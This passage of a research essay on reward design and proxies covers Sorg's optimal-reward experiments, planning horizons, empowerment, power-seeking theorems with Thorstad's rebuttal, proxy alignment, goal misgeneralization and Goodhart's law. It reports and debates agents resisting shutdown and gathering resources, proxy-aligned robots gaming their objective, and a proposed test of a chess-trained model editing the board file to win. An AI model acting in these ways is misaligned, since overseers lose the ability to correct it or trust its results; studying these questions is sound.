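Here *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that state. An action it last took two steps ago earns 0.5, and one it last took twenty steps ago earns 0.95. The agent's reward was a weighted sum of this bonus and the reward for eating.

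They searched for the best pair of weights at each planning depth from 0 to 9, then compared the resulting reward with the true reward over 200 runs of 200,000 steps. At depth 0 the bird moves at random, so the reward makes no difference. At depth 8 or more, the true reward already gives optimal behaviour. At depths 1 to 7, the bonus helped a great deal. At some depths, a bird with the designed reward did at least as well as one that planned two steps further with the true reward. The bird has five possible actions, so planning two steps further means considering 25 times as many plans.

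Using V* at the leaves would have worked even better, because it would make a one-step planner optimal once the bird had learned how its world works. But the bonus doesn't require knowing where worms appear. It replaces aimless wandering with a systematic search that tends to bring the bird within planning range of the next worm.

### Limits that deeper planning does not remove

Sorg and colleagues also tested birds with effectively unlimited lookahead but a faulty picture of the world. In one experiment, the bird could see the worm only when they were on the same square. In the "dark room", it could not tell two squares apart. In the "windy" world, a fan blew it away from the worm, and its model could not represent the link between the wind and the worm's position. The table gives the average number of steps per worm, so lower is better.

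| World | Random moves | True reward | Designed reward | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 167 | about 116,000 | 13 | 9 |
| Dark room | 227 | 72 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| Windy | 556 | 30 | 12.4 | 12.1 |

In the hidden-worm world, the comparison agent keeps track of where it has already looked. In the other two worlds, the comparison agent is the best agent that avoids the squares where its model is wrong.

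When the worm was hidden, the bird that planned for the true reward did far worse than one moving at random, presumably because its faulty model made it keep returning to the same places. The bonus for neglected actions removed most of the problem. In the dark room, the bird with the true reward kept going in and out of the same side because its model predicted it would sometimes come out on the other side. The designed reward penalised squares where the model had often been wrong, so the bird took the long way round.

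A bird with a perfect model would walk straight through the dark room. The designed reward is therefore a proxy for what this bird can achieve, and it discourages a route that a better agent should take.

### Rewards that depend on the route

The bonus for neglected actions and the penalty for model errors are not potential-based. Sorg, Singh and Lewis proved in 2011 that a general reward can express preferences that no evaluation function at the leaves of the planning tree can. Suppose an agent can go from one state to another through intermediate state A or B, and neither route earns any true reward. An evaluation function scores only the state where the plan ends, so both routes get the same score.

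A potential-based reward cannot separate the two routes either. Suppose there is no discounting and the potentials are 2 at the start, 10 at A, 0 at B and 5 at the end. The route through A earns 8 and then −5, and the route through B earns −2 and then 5, so both total 3. A general reward can subtract 1 point for entering A, and the agent will then go through B.

A planner that calculates every route exactly doesn't need this freedom, because using V* at the leaves already makes it optimal. But most planners in large environments estimate a route's value from a sample of possible outcomes. A leaf score depends only on the final state, so it cannot correct for errors in these estimates that depend on the route.

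One such planner, Sparse Sampling, draws a fixed number of possible outcomes for each action. Suppose it draws two, and a move has a 10 per cent chance of dropping the agent into a pit. In 81 per cent of cases, both samples miss the pit and the move looks safe. In 18 per cent, one sample hits the pit and the risk looks like 50 per cent. In the remaining 1 per cent, both samples hit the pit and the fall looks certain.

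The planner also tends to overestimate values, because it picks the action with the highest estimate. If two actions are each worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the higher of the two estimates averages 0.5. This happens at every level of the tree, so the error grows with depth.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis measured the effect in a game they called Marble Maze. Each maze is a grid of 25 squares with eight pits, and the start and the goal are in opposite corners. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, and the agent goes back to the start when it reaches the goal or a pit. A fifth of its moves send it sideways by mistake. The planner sampled two outcomes per action and planned one to four steps ahead.

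They fitted both a general reward and a leaf score to the planner by repeatedly adjusting the parameters in whatever direction raised the true reward. The general reward did better than the leaf score at every depth and came close to optimal play. When they used the exact V* as the leaf score, planning one step ahead beat planning three steps ahead, because the leaf scores were already perfect and the extra steps only added sampling errors. In the classic cases of lookahead pathology, the errors come from the evaluation function, but here they all came from the search.

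The result was similar for UCT, the common version of Monte Carlo tree search, in a maze where moves never went wrong. UCT averages over all the routes it has tried, including poor ones from early in the search, which lowers its estimates of good moves. With general rewards, UCT again played close to optimally at every depth from 1 to 15, while leaf scores helped less at 15 steps than at 5. At 5 steps, the fitted leaf score also beat V*, the best estimate of a state's true value.

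The general rewards had an advantage in these mazes because they could take a separate value for every combination of state, action and next state, while a leaf score has only one value per state. In his thesis, Sorg removed this advantage in an experiment with Othello. Both methods used the same 64 weights, one for each square, and gave a positive or negative score depending on whose disc was there. The leaf score applied the weights only to the last position in each line of play. The general reward applied them to every position in the line, so a corner taken early counted many times.

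The program used UCT with 100 sampled lines per move, and played against a copy that planned equally far ahead but used only the true reward. The general reward again helped most at an intermediate depth. It gave no advantage over leaf scores when the program looked two moves ahead, beat all the leaf scores that Sorg tried at sixteen moves, and did about as well as the best of them at thirty-two. He suggested that 100 samples were too few for either method to correct the errors in lines that long.

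### A better planner with the same reward

Sorg and colleagues fitted a new reward for each planning depth. Their results show how much a designed reward can help a planner of a given depth, but not how a reward fitted to a shallow planner would affect a deeper one. That effect matters if the agent later gets a faster computer and can plan further ahead.

An invented example shows how badly this can go. A walker moves along squares numbered 0 to 4, with a goal just beyond square 4. Reaching the goal earns 5 points, the only true reward, and returns the walker to square 0. The walker plans only one step ahead, so the designer guides it with a bonus of *n* points for entering square *n*. From square 2 it can earn 3 by going forward or 1 by going back, so it goes forward. From square 4 it can earn 5 at the goal or 3 by going back, so it goes to the goal. It reaches the goal every five steps,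 which is the best possible result.

Now let the walker look two steps ahead with the same reward. These are its options on square 4:

| Plan from square 4 | With a bonus for entering each square | With a score for the last square only |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal, then enter square 1 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Go back to square 3, then return to 4 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0 + 4 = 4 |

With the bonuses, the walker turns back each time it gets to square 4, so it never reaches the goal again. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because moving between squares 3 and 4 earns 3.5 points per step and a full circuit earns only 3. If the designer uses the same numbers as leaf scores, the walker finishes at either depth, because the score counts only once.

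Sorg's thesis contains a real case of this kind, although the limit is the agent's lifespan, not its lookahead. An agent on a small grid can eat worms, worth 0.04 each, or carry a worm to another corner and use it to catch a fish worth 1. Fishing yields more reward per step but takes longer to learn. Sorg searched for the best reward for each lifespan from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. Up to 25,000 steps, the best reward led the agent to live on worms, and from 26,000 steps it led the agent to fish. He then plotted the progress of one agent with the reward for 25,000 steps and another with the reward for 26,000. The first soon settled on eating worms and earned a steady 0.04 per step. The second took about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, and then earned more per step. An agent that has the reward designed for the shorter life but lives longer keeps eating worms even after fishing would have earned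 it more.

More encouragingly, when Sorg and colleagues swapped the rewards fitted to the dark room and the windy world, each still worked well in the other world. Rounding the weights to simple numbers made little difference. But the bird had the same kind of faulty model in both worlds, so the swap didn't test whether the rewards would still work for a better agent.

They also fitted rewards for a two-jointed robot arm that must swing its tip above a line as quickly as possible. The true reward is −1 for every step until it succeeds. The designed reward was about *h* − 0.1 per step, where *h* is the height of the tip on a scale from −1 to 1 and the line is at 0.5. Nearly the same reward was best whether learners represented the arm's position coarsely or finely, and it helped all learners except those with the coarsest representation.

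That is some evidence that one reward can suit agents of different ability. However, this reward has a flaw that a more capable agent might exploit. A controller that could hold the tip just below the line would earn almost 0.4 points per step until it finished. The learners in the experiment evidently did not find a way to do this, and it may be impossible with the arm's motor.

Sorg and colleagues conjectured that unbounded agents gain nothing from a separately designed reward, because they can maximise the true reward directly. But a reward designed for a weak agent can become harmful as the agent improves, as the walker shows. A potential-based reward becomes harmless instead, because its influence fades as the agent looks further ahead. This favours potential-based rewards when the planner is likely to improve, and general rewards when its limits are fixed and well understood.

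### Shorter horizons

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and make the agent give less weight to distant rewards, usually by lowering the discount factor. An agent with discount factor γ plans over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 10 steps for γ = 0.9.

Limited lookahead is the reason for using proxies, but it can also help an agent. In 2015 Nan Jiang and colleagues, including Singh and Lewis, showed that an agent can do better by the designer's own measure if it plans with a smaller discount factor than the designer's, when it has learned its model of the world from too little data. A long plan relies on the model many times, and each mistake can affect all the rewards that follow it.

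The choice of horizon is a trade-off between two kinds of loss. For a simplified version, suppose that each step earns at most 1 point and that the designer cares about 100 steps. An agent that plans over *H* steps ignores rewards worth up to 100 − H. This is the bias. If the model's error is *e*, relying on it can cost up to about eH², leaving out constant factors. The worst possible loss is the sum of the two:

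| Planning horizon | Small model error (0.002) | Medium error (0.01) | Large error (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 90 | 91 | 95 |
| 50 steps | 55 | 75 | 175 |
| 100 steps | 20 | 100 | 500 |

The agent should plan over all 100 steps if its model is accurate, about 50 if the model has a medium error, and about 10 if the error is large. These figures are limits and not predictions. A limit of 100 or more guarantees nothing, because the agent can lose only 100 points.

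Jiang and colleagues compared the problem to overfitting, in which a formula with too many parameters fits the noise in its data. With a longer horizon, more policies can be optimal, so the agent has more chances to pick one that looks good only because its model is wrong.

Shortening the horizon has the drawback that the agent may no longer see any reward at all, like the bird that cannot plan as far as a worm. In 2021 Ching-An Cheng and colleagues combined a shorter horizon with an estimate of what lies beyond it. Their method takes a rough guess *h* at the value of each state and a number λ between 0 and 1. The agent then plans with

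reward = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′), and discount factor = λγ.

With λ = 1, this is the original problem. With λ = 0, the agent looks one step ahead and relies on the guess for everything after that. For values in between, the agent behaves as if its search had probability 1 − λ of stopping after each step, at which point it would use the guess to score the state it had reached. If λ is 0.9, the search runs for ten steps on average. The method works like a search of varying depth with an evaluation function at its leaves.

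If the guess is exactly V*, a shorter horizon introduces no bias, because the guess and the remaining plan agree about the value of the next state:

r + (1 − λ)γV*(s′) + λγV*(s′) = r + γV*(s′)

If the designer's guess is poor, a small λ makes the agent act on its errors, while a large λ brings back the difficulty of planning far ahead. The best λ depends on whether the guess or the agent's long-range planning is more reliable.

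The formula is also closely related to potential-based shaping. If the agent receives the bonus γh(s′) − h(s) but plans with the smaller discount factor λγ, it ranks policies exactly as it does in Cheng's method. The bonus no longer cancels completely, because the designer calculated it for a longer horizon than the agent uses. Shaping is therefore guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if the bonus and the agent use the same discount factor.

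Gupta and colleagues have a program choose both the reward and the horizon. The designer supplies the true reward and an extra reward that may or may not help, such as one for getting closer to a goal. An inner process trains the agent on a mixture of the two. An outer process adjusts the mixture and the discount factor to raise the true reward that the trained agent earns, minus a penalty that grows with the discount factor.

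The penalty favours rewards that work even for an agent with a short horizon. Gupta and colleagues point out that frequent rewards are not enough for this. An agent that gets −1 in every state except the goal receives a reward at every step, but it can't tell from those rewards which way to go. A reward that works at a small discount factor has to distinguish good actions from bad ones soon after the agent takes them.

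If the extra reward is misleading, as it was for the bicycle, the outer process can reduce its weight to zero. Gupta and colleagues report good performance even with badly chosen extra rewards. The outer process can detect a bad reward only because it evaluates the trained agent on the true reward. The process also fits the mixture to a particular learning algorithm, partly to make up for that algorithm's weaknesses, so a designer who changes the algorithm has reason to refit the mixture.

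## From 2005: Control as a general proxy, and means that agents keep as goals

Shannon, Samuel and Rosenbloom each had to work out what to count in one game. Slater had guessed that a lead in mobility might decide contests of many kinds. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv at the University of Hertfordshire proposed a measure of control for any agent that has actions and sensors. In *Empowerment*, they objected that designers have to devise and adjust a new utility function for each case, and offered this single function instead. The title of their companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, summarizes their advice.

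Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and they don't decide this by imagining their whole future with and without one. *Empowerment*, an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), uses this example to explain what the measure is for. Having more options is a proxy for being prepared, which is a proxy for doing well later.

### Counting what an agent can bring about

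Empowerment is the most information that an agent's next *n* actions can carry about the state that follows, as far as the agent can sense it. In symbols, it is the largest possible value of

H(S) − H(S | A),

where S is what the agent senses after *n* steps and A is its sequence of actions. H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about S before anyone knows what the agent will do, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do, whatever it actually does.

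If every action has one definite result, the second term is zero. The first term is largest when all reachable states are equally likely, and it then equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states. Each legal move in chess leads to a different position, so one-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of legal moves, or about 4.9 bits for 30 moves.

Because empowerment uses a logarithm, losing a move matters more when few moves remain. Shannon's function subtracts 2.7 points whether a player's legal moves fall from 30 to 3 or from 40 to 13, but empowerment falls by 3.3 bits in the first case and 1.6 in the second. Iago's formula for Othello mobility also gave more weight to differences when moves were scarce. Both game programs compared the two players, however, while empowerment describes one agent. Salge and colleagues report that when several agents each maximise their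 own empowerment, the result can resemble a zero-sum game or leave them all with plenty of control, depending on the environment.

Randomness in the outcomes of actions reduces empowerment even if the number of actions stays the same. Suppose an agent has two actions, and each leads to its intended state 90 per cent of the time and to the other state 10 per cent of the time. Its empowerment is about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if both actions always worked.

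Assuming that an agent picks its actions at random can hide an important option. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. With random choice, the actions carry only 0.08 bits of information about the resulting state. They would carry one bit if the agent chose the last action half the time, and this is the agent's empowerment.

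### Where it helps and where it misleads

Klyubin and his colleagues first tried the measure in a maze of 100 squares, where the agent could move in four directions or stay put. Five steps allow 3,125 sequences of actions, but many of them end on the same square. The agent could reach between 11 and 46 squares depending on where it started, so its empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits.

Squares with high empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to every other square in the maze. An agent that looks five steps ahead cannot calculate that average, but it can estimate from its local options how central its position is, which is what a proxy for a bounded agent should let it do. Salge and colleagues report that later work found a similar relationship in a world with a movable box and in randomly generated networks, and that empowerment has also worked as a guide for balancing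 a pole.

The box experiments show how much empowerment depends on the agent's abilities. If the agent can push the box and see it, empowerment is higher near the box, because the agent can move it to different places. If the agent can push the box but not see it, the box makes no difference. If the box is immovable, empowerment is lower nearby, because the box blocks the agent's movement.

Empowerment was no longer linked to centrality when the box was too far for the agent to reach within its horizon. The agent's options then looked the same as in an empty room, although a few more steps would have given it new ones. A chess program's piece count fails in the same way when a decisive move lies one ply beyond its search depth.

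The worm-hunting bird's grid shows two further problems. The worms appear at the right-hand ends of three corridors, which join only on the left. Suppose the bird senses just its own position. The table compares the middle square on the left, where the corridors meet, with the far end of the top corridor:

| Steps ahead | Squares reachable from the junction | Empowerment (bits) | Squares reachable from the corridor's end | Empowerment (bits) |
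|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 7 | 2.8 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 9 | 3.2 | 9 | 3.2 |

With a horizon of one to three steps, a bird that maximises empowerment goes to the junction, stays there and never eats. Salge and colleagues give this as a clear reason not to use the measure. If the state someone wants the agent to reach has low empowerment, the agent will not seek it.

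With a horizon of six steps, every square scores the same, so the bird has no basis for choosing. The same happens in the 100-square maze at 100 steps, where empowerment is 6.6 bits everywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since an agent that can reach everything sees no difference between places. Looking further ahead usually makes a program less dependent on its proxy, but here it makes the proxy useless without supplying anything better. Empowerment needs a horizon long enough to reach the important features of the world but short enough that those features still affect the score.

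### Empowering someone else

An AI assistant could maximise a person's empowerment instead of its own. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines empowerment for a person who shares an environment with a robot. The person may react to events as they happen, whereas in most earlier work the agent fixed its sequence of actions in advance. The calculation averages over the robot's actions, so a change in the robot's behaviour can raise or lower the person's empowerment.

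The definition gives the total number of bits over a period, so it can be compared with the information needed to specify a goal. Specifying one of eight equally likely goals takes three bits. If the robot behaves so that the person's actions can convey only one bit, she cannot reliably bring about a different outcome for each goal.

The formula contains no goal, so in principle the assistant doesn't have to guess what the person wants. But it can still have the bird's problem. Suppose a woman in a wheelchair is in a hall with eight closed doors. An assistant that can only open doors will give her more options by opening them. An assistant that can also steer the wheelchair might keep her in the hall, because the bathroom she wants to reach has only one exit. Empowerment is a safer aim when the assistant can't raise it by overriding the person's choices.

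### Average value over many goals

Empowerment counts the states an agent can reach, regardless of what they are worth. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues measured how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. The philosopher David Thorstad restates their definition in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024):

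Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The average is over reward functions R drawn from some distribution, and V* is the optimal value under each one. The formula subtracts R(s), the current state's reward, because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next. The factor in front turns the total into a per-step figure and keeps it finite as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

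Suppose the agent stands outside *k* rooms and will enter one and stay there. Each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent picks the best room, which is worth k/(k + 1) on average. Its power is therefore 0.50 with one room, 0.67 with two and 0.90 with nine. As with empowerment, each extra option adds less than the last.

The discount factor determines how much distant options count. Suppose the nine rooms lie beyond a passage that takes one step to cross and has a random reward of its own. The agent's power is 0.5 + 0.4γ. At γ = 0.1 this is 0.54, less than the 0.67 it would have directly outside two rooms. At γ = 0.9 it is 0.86. The nine distant rooms give more power than the two nearby ones only if γ is above about 0.42.

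Power takes account of what the options are worth, but it is harder to use as a proxy than empowerment because calculating it requires V* for many goals. An agent that could calculate those values would not need a proxy for one of the goals. Turner and colleagues used the definition of power to prove theorems about agents that already act optimally.

By one theorem, if the paths available from a state include a copy of all the paths available from another, then the first state has at least as much power as the second under most reward distributions, for any discount factor. (A copy may have different states, as long as swapping their labels makes the paths match.) By another theorem, if two actions lead to separate regions, and the first region contains a copy of the second, then the first action is at least as likely to be optimal as the second under most reward distributions.

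"Most" here means most of the ways to arrange the rewards among the states. Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two connected states and stay in either one. The three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, which can be arranged in six ways. A far-sighted agent shuts down only if shutdown has the reward of 3, which happens in two of the six arrangements. In the other four, it enters the room.

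The discount factor also matters. If γ is below 0.5, the agent cares mainly about the state it enters first, and it prefers the room in only three of the six orders. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only "at least as many", but having more options is no longer an advantage.

Turner and colleagues concluded from results like these that agents with a wide range of goals would tend to avoid being shut down. They also conjectured that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, had modelled resources directly. Their agent acts in several regions of a universe, and can take more actions when it has more resources. They prove that if the agent does not care about a region, it loses nothing by taking resources there, as long as doing so yields at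 least as many resources as it uses. They conclude that the agent will take them unless its goals give it a reason not to.

Their argument relies on the premise that more freedom of action never hurts an agent. This is true for an agent that always finds its best plan, but not for every bounded agent. In Nau's model of lookahead pathology, for example, extra moves gave a program more chances to mistake a lost position for a won one.

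### Thorstad's objections

Some writers use these theorems to support the claim that advanced AI systems would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the theorems offer little support for this claim. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it because he also cares about other people and the law. Likewise, an agent's tendency to keep its options open does not show how much it would sacrifice to do so.

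He also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents. The theorems give every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, but designers choose rewards on purpose. Most rearrangements of the true moral values would favour insulting or robbing an old lady over helping her, but this is no reason to expect a moderately decent agent to rob her. And he finds it odd to assume an agent is intelligent enough to overpower humanity while modelling its mind with simple reinforcement learning, which captures only part of human thought.

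One of Thorstad's objections uses the counting argument to reach the opposite conclusion. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has 98 states and the room has two, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 98 per cent of arrangements. By the same reasoning, most far-sighted agents would choose Dreamland.

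A defender of the theorems could reply that a sophisticated agent would see all these states as roughly equivalent to shutdown. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the original argument is no longer convincing. If the defender instead accepts that agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless.

Two papers offer partial replies. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent will leave the human region alone only if its goals give weight to what happens there, and that even this may not be enough. Thorstad answers that designers set those weights and could make them large. In a 2022 paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculated that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an agent, which would bring the counting argument closer to real training. Thorstad considers this a separate claim that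 needs its own evidence.

His objections do not invalidate the theorems, which explain why options are useful when nobody knows which goal they will serve, as with mobility in chess. But the theorems do not establish how often training in practice produces an agent that puts options ahead of everything else.

### Why evolution might reward a means

The agents in these theorems want options only for what they lead to. An agent can also want a means for its own sake, and *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) offers an evolutionary explanation. The paper treats evolution as a designer that evaluates an animal by its reproductive success but can give the animal any rewards. Sorg and colleagues later turned this separation between evaluation and reward into the optimal reward problem.

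In their first experiment, a simulated animal lives on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness is the number of steps on which it has just eaten. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal cannot eat, and a drink lasts ten steps on average. The animal learns by trial and error over a life of 75,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions and measured the average fitness that each produced. This was the best:

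| Animal's condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Just fed, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Just fed, not thirsty | 0.5 |

The animal spends nearly all its time hungry, so the first two rows, which penalise thirst by 0.04, matter most. Every reward function that beat the best one based on eating alone also penalised thirst. But the penalty had to be about the right size. Some reward functions kept the animals free of thirst far more of the time, but those animals ate too rarely.

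If only eating were rewarded, the animal would still drink eventually, once it had learned that drinking makes eating possible. The penalty for thirst saves it some of that learning. Each animal has to discover where the water is, because that differs from one life to the next, but water is useful in every life, so evolution can build in the penalty.

A second experiment put food inside boxes that the animal had to open. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of some 54,000 reward functions gave slightly more reward for opening a box than for being hungry without opening one. Animals with this reward opened boxes throughout the first half of their lives, although it got them no food, and ate at a steady rate as soon as food appeared. Animals rewarded only for eating still had to learn to open boxes to get food. Singh, Lewis and colleagues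 describe the experiment in more detail in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*.

Singh and colleagues cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who reached a similar conclusion about human preferences. A person who fully understood how the world works would have the most descendants by aiming directly for that, but for everyone else it helps to value eating and sex for their own sake.

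An animal can also come to value a means by learning that it leads to something rewarding. Psychologists call this secondary reward, and the learned value fades if the means stops leading to the reward. Curiosity does not seem to work this way. Hungry rats will sometimes explore a new place instead of eating, and monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. Children start exploring soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to rewards, and exploration stays appealing without any further link to food.

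The difference matters when circumstances change. If the boxes stayed empty for good, an animal that had only learned to associate them with food would lose interest, while one with a built-in reward for opening them would keep opening them.

### Proxy alignment

Like evolution, training a neural network selects for one thing but may produce a system that pursues another. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) considers trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. It calls such a system proxy aligned if its objective matches the training objective in the training environments but not everywhere.

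They describe two ways for this to happen, using a cleaning robot that earns its score in training for a clean floor:

- In side-effect alignment, pursuing the proxy produces the true objective as a by-product. A robot that wants to sweep dusty floors as often as possible will leave them clean. If it later finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again, it will do so.
- In instrumental alignment, the system pursues the true objective as a means to its proxy. A robot that wants dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean the floor because that is where the dust is. If it later comes across a potted plant, it may vacuum up the soil.

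The robot's training scores all match those of a robot whose only goal is a clean floor. To tell the two robots apart, someone has to test them in a situation where their objectives conflict.

### Keys and chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes that contained keys and chests. An agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

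The number of chests an agent can open is at most the number of keys or the number of chests, whichever is smaller. In a training maze with three keys and six chests, the agent can open three chests, and it needs every key to do so. An agent that wants both keys and chests therefore does as well there as one that wants only chests. In a test maze with six keys and three chests, the last three keys have no use. The trained agents kept collecting keys they did not need, often before they had opened all the chests.

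The agents could still open chests, and the designers had given them the right reward, but the training mazes contained no case in which an extra key was useless. Slater's master games had a similar gap, since masters seldom expose their queen to gain mobility.

Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind reported a related case later in 2022. Their agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. In training, the episodes were short and monsters were always around, so shields were useful throughout. In longer episodes, the agent kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on longer episodes did not do this, which suggests that experiencing the changed situation is enough to correct the error.

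It is less clear that the agents in these experiments had keys or shields as goals. They may have learned an estimate that picking up a key leads to reward, which was accurate in training and then went out of date. Singh and colleagues would call this a secondary reward. Letting the agents keep learning in mazes with too many keys could test this. Only chests earn reward, so further learning should correct an outdated estimate. A proxy that the agents pursued as a goal might be harder to remove, especially if they could choose which mazes to enter and so avoid the experience that would change it.

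### Whether game programs have goals

Some people doubt that a game program has any goal, even winning. The online essay *Chess bots do not have goals* argues that a program really trying to win would object to illegal moves or make some of its own, bait weak opponents into mistakes, and look for more games to play. Even strong chess programs do none of this, because their training never rewarded it.

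The essay accepts that "trying to win" predicts a program's choice among legal moves very well. But many different goals would produce the same legal moves, and only a few of those goals would look like a desire to win in any other setting. Its author sees nothing in the training that would select those few.

One item on the list depends on how the program was trained. The adversary that beat KataGo did lure it into mistakes, because it had trained against KataGo. The adversary still used only legal moves, which fits the essay's broader claim that a program learns to exploit what its training rewards.

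In the discussion below the essay, an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, disagrees about why chess programs are harmless. He thinks they do pursue winning, and very consistently over long games, but are safe because they can only output chess moves and people can check all the possible outputs in advance. The essay's author replies that narrow training matters more than the number of outputs, and predicts that a language model trained to play chess might become very good without acquiring any desire to win.

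Part of the disagreement is about the word "goal". The author reserves it for a system whose behaviour has a simple description in every setting, while the MIRI employee would use it for behaviour within the game. Records of chess games can't settle which usage is better, because both people expect the same moves.

Some experiments could still separate the underlying predictions. Within the game, researchers could change the rules so that a player wins by losing all her pieces, then update the program's search but not its evaluation function. Near the end of the game, the search would find the new wins. Earlier, the old evaluation would still steer the program towards keeping its pieces. The point at which its play changed would show how much of its pursuit of winning came from calculating outcomes and how much from a proxy fixed by training.

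Testing this outside the game requires a system that can do more than move pieces. Researchers could train one copy of a language model extensively to win at chess and leave another copy without that training, then give both a chess position and a way to win that isn't a chess move, such as editing the file that stores the board. Neither copy should be told to win. If the essay is right, chess training should not change how often the model edits the file. If the trained copy edits it more often, and more training increases the effect, then an aim learned in a narrow game can carry over to actions that the game never included.

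## From 2018: Mathematical accounts of when a proxy parts from its goal

A mobility count, a reward for cycling towards a goal and KataGo's estimates of its winning chances can all mislead a program that maximises them, but for different reasons. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted such failures into four varieties of Goodhart's law. All four can occur in chess:

- In the regressional variety, the proxy contains some error, and choosing the highest score also selects for error. If thirty moves are about equally good, the one a program rates highest is probably one it overrates.
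- In the extremal variety, a relationship that holds for ordinary values breaks down at extreme ones. Mobility went with winning in Slater's master games, but a program that maximises mobility may bring its queen out on the second move, which masters seldom do.
- In the causal variety, the proxy and the goal go together, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Mobility may be partly a sign of skill, and a weak player who gains mobility doesn't become more skilful.
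- In the adversarial variety, someone else exploits the proxy. An opponent who knows that a program counts pieces can offer it a pawn that lures its queen away from the defence of its king.

A mistake can belong to several varieties. The early queen move is extremal, but it also becomes adversarial once an opponent starts playing to provoke it. The classification also gives no way to calculate how much damage a proxy will do or when the damage will start. Later researchers worked this out for simple models.

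### Selecting for error

Most of these models write the proxy M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ:

M = G + ξ

Suppose an agent picks the candidate with the highest proxy score out of 100. The goal and the discrepancy are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy is their sum, so it has variance 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen candidate scores about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55 on the proxy. On average, the goal and the discrepancy contribute equally to this score, so the candidate's true value averages half of it, or 1.77.

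| Candidates | Proxy score of the chosen one | Its true value | True value if the agent could choose by the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

In this model, the chosen option's proxy score is twice its true value, and the gap between them grows as the search continues. But the true value also keeps growing, and it is always 71 per cent of what the agent could get if it chose by true value directly.

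El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, instead measure the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring candidates. They prove that in the normal case this correlation falls towards zero as the top group shrinks, but extremely slowly. In the example above, it is 0.71 among all candidates, 0.30 among the top 1 per cent and 0.19 among the top one in a million. Across these three groups, the average true value rises from 0 to 1.9 and then 3.5. A falling correlation therefore shows only that the proxy is bad at ranking the best candidates against one another, and is poor evidence that it has stopped helping.

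### Heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution, but not under a heavy-tailed one. In a power law with exponent 2.5, for example, doubling the size of an error makes it about 5.7 times less likely, however large the error already is.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that a discrepancy of this kind can cancel everything that selection has gained. For an illustration, let the goal be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Let the discrepancy be at least 0.1, and let it exceed any larger number x with probability (0.1/x)^2.5. The proxy looks excellent, because its correlation with the goal is 0.89. This is what happens as the agent becomes more selective:

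| Candidates kept | Lowest proxy score among them | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Top 11% | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| Top 6.5% | 1.1 | 0.88 |
| About 1 in 730 | 2 | 0.64 |
| About 1 in 88,000 | 10 | 0.52 |

The true value rises at first, then falls back almost to where it began. To score 10 on the proxy, a candidate with the best possible true value, 1, needs a discrepancy of 9, and a candidate with the worst, 0, needs one of 10. Under the power law, the smaller discrepancy is only 1.3 times as likely as the larger, so a score of 10 gives almost no information about the true value. If the discrepancies were normally distributed, the smaller one would be far more likely, and a high score would still indicate a good candidate.

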